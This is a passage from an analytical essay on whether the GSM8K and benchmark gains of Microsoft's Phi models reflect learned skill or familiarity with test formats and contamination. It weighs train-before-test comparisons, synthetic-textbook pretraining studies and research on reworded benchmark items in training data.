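Another approach is to remove the advantage of familiarity before comparing models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first published this idea in July 2024. Their finding that equal practice eliminated the 19-point GSM8K lead of newer models depends on a formula for the accuracy A that a model should have:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used for training, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above r, the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ, the important quantity, is the average lead of the newer models over older ones with the same amount of training.

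The practice material was Orca-Math and MetaMathQA, which other researchers had built from GSM8K and MATH training questions. Three passes through this material helped the older models much more than the newer ones.

Giving the older and newer models equal practice makes the comparison fairer, but the disappearance of the newer models' lead does not show that their earlier practice taught only a test format. Solving 600,000 word problems can also teach a model math, and the older models may have caught up by learning it.

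A second experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separates format from content much better, though it doesn't test math. In the usual versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the model is given a question without the possible answers, and its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no lead over older ones in this format. When the researchers listed the possible answers in the prompt and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag, with the same questions. Training on other multiple-choice questions removed nearly all of this lead.

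Leaked test items are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorized the answers should have benefited in both versions. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions rather than at the subject matter. The reverse experiment, in which the researchers removed the answer options from MMLU, gave a similar result, with the newer models' lead falling from 6.8 points to 0.8.

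Giving models the same practice can also change how model families rank. On both MMLU and GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 did better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of research models. Qwen's training had explicitly included instructions and responses. After all three families received the same practice, none was clearly better than the others for its amount of training.

These findings support the critics' general argument, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested no Phi model among their 56 base models or the additional chat models. They also used the public GSM8K test set rather than fresh problems. Phi-2 seems to meet their conditions, since it is a base model and Microsoft has published its training token count. By their estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, Phi-2 used about a quarter as much computing power as Llama 2 7B. The estimate leaves out the computing power that Phi-2's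 teacher models used to write the synthetic text, so Phi-2 would have an advantage in the comparison.

Microsoft had a web-trained model of the same size and design as phi-1.5, so it could have run a version of this test by training that model on TinyGSM too. If the model had reached about 68%, like phi-1.5, the textbooks' main contribution to GSM8K accuracy would have been early practice. If it had stayed near 57%, like a model that started from scratch, the textbooks would have contributed something that exercises cannot quickly replace.

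### Textbook-style data outside Microsoft

Independent researchers have since trained models on their own textbook-style data. The largest such study is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mainly at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write the textbooks from outlines based on web text, for several audiences and often with exercises.

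Models trained only on these textbooks did clearly worse than models trained on unfiltered web text. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on one third textbooks and two thirds web text overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage seemed to shrink in larger models. Models trained on two thirds textbooks did worse than those trained on web text alone.

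In a finer search for the best proportion, small training runs did best with less than 5% textbooks. The best share rose with the scale of training but generally stayed below the 30% or so that worked best for rewritten web text. The Phi models used far more synthetic text, which made up about 80% of phi-1.5's training and 40% of Phi-4's, not counting rewritten web pages or synthetic code.

This does not mean that Microsoft chose badly, because Kang and colleagues tested how well their models predicted ordinary English text from 14 sources, deliberately leaving out math and code. Phi's developers claim that synthetic text has an advantage in reasoning, and concede that it is a poor source of general knowledge, as the TriviaQA results show. Microsoft also used stronger models to write its textbooks than Kang and colleagues used to generate their data, although in a separate test of theirs,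 a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than an 8-billion-parameter one at rewriting web text for training.

The study is evidence against any claim that textbooks are simply better training data than the web. It did not test the models on any math problems, so it does not show whether Phi's exercises teach math or a test format.

The results of a July 2026 study are more favorable to textbooks. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and two universities asked whether it matters that a textbook is organized as a book. One language model planned each book's table of contents from documents on the topic, and another wrote the sections using those documents as sources. This produced 686,000 textbooks on more than 15,000 subjects.

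The researchers trained five copies of a model on 200 billion tokens each, changing only the 8% of the data that came from books. The table shows four of the five versions, with each version's average over 28 benchmarks and its scores on two math tests. CMATH consists of Chinese elementary-school problems.

| Book portion of the training data | Average | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete synthetic textbooks | 55.9 | 50.1 | 85.2 |
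| The same text as separate sections | 54.9 | 49.7 | 85.0 |
| Source documents rewritten one at a time | 54.7 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| Original books | 54.8 | 50.7 | 82.8 |

The first two rows are the most useful for the dispute over Phi, because both models trained on exactly the same words. Any test item hidden in the textbooks was available to both, so contamination cannot easily explain why complete books did better. Document length does not explain it either, because the average was again 54.9 in the fifth version, where the researchers joined sections from different books into documents as long as the complete books.

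The order of explanations in a textbook therefore seems to have some value of its own, as Phi's developers would expect. But the effect is small, and some of it may be due to chance, since Tao and colleagues trained only one model per version. In math, there is little sign of an effect. Keeping the books whole added 0.4 points on MATH and 0.2 on CMATH. The model with the original books scored highest on MATH, and its 2.3-point deficit on CMATH is small enough to be due to chance.

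The researchers removed books that shared a run of 13 words with a test item, but this filter would miss reworded items. Their math tests were public benchmarks, so this study does not show how textbooks affect accuracy on fresh problems either.

### Reworded test items in real training data

Deliberately training a model on reworded test items shows what effect contamination can have, but not how often it happens. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for contamination in the published training data of the open model Olmo 3. They found many texts that matched test items in substance, even though the developers had tried hard to filter them out.

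The researchers then trained models on data with a realistic proportion of reworded benchmark items. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount even on items from the same benchmark that had no reworded version in the data. Such gains would also appear on a replica of the benchmark. This supports the critics' concern that a model can improve at one benchmark's kind of question without anybody intending it. But the study did not cover grade-school math or Phi, and the amount of reworded material in Phi's data may be quite different.

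One of its results favors Phi's developers. Training on reworded MBPP tasks also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related test, whereas training on reworded MuSR items produced no such carryover. At least in coding, then, near-copies of test items can teach a model something useful beyond the benchmark they came from. Phi-1's coding exercises had a similar effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers check every benchmark gain against a related test, since a gain on only one of the two suggests a narrow improvement. They also propose a small, openly available model for detecting problems that are the same in substance, and ask developers to report how many duplicates they find. Microsoft could search Phi's synthetic exercises this way and publish the number of reworded GSM8K problems without releasing the exercises.
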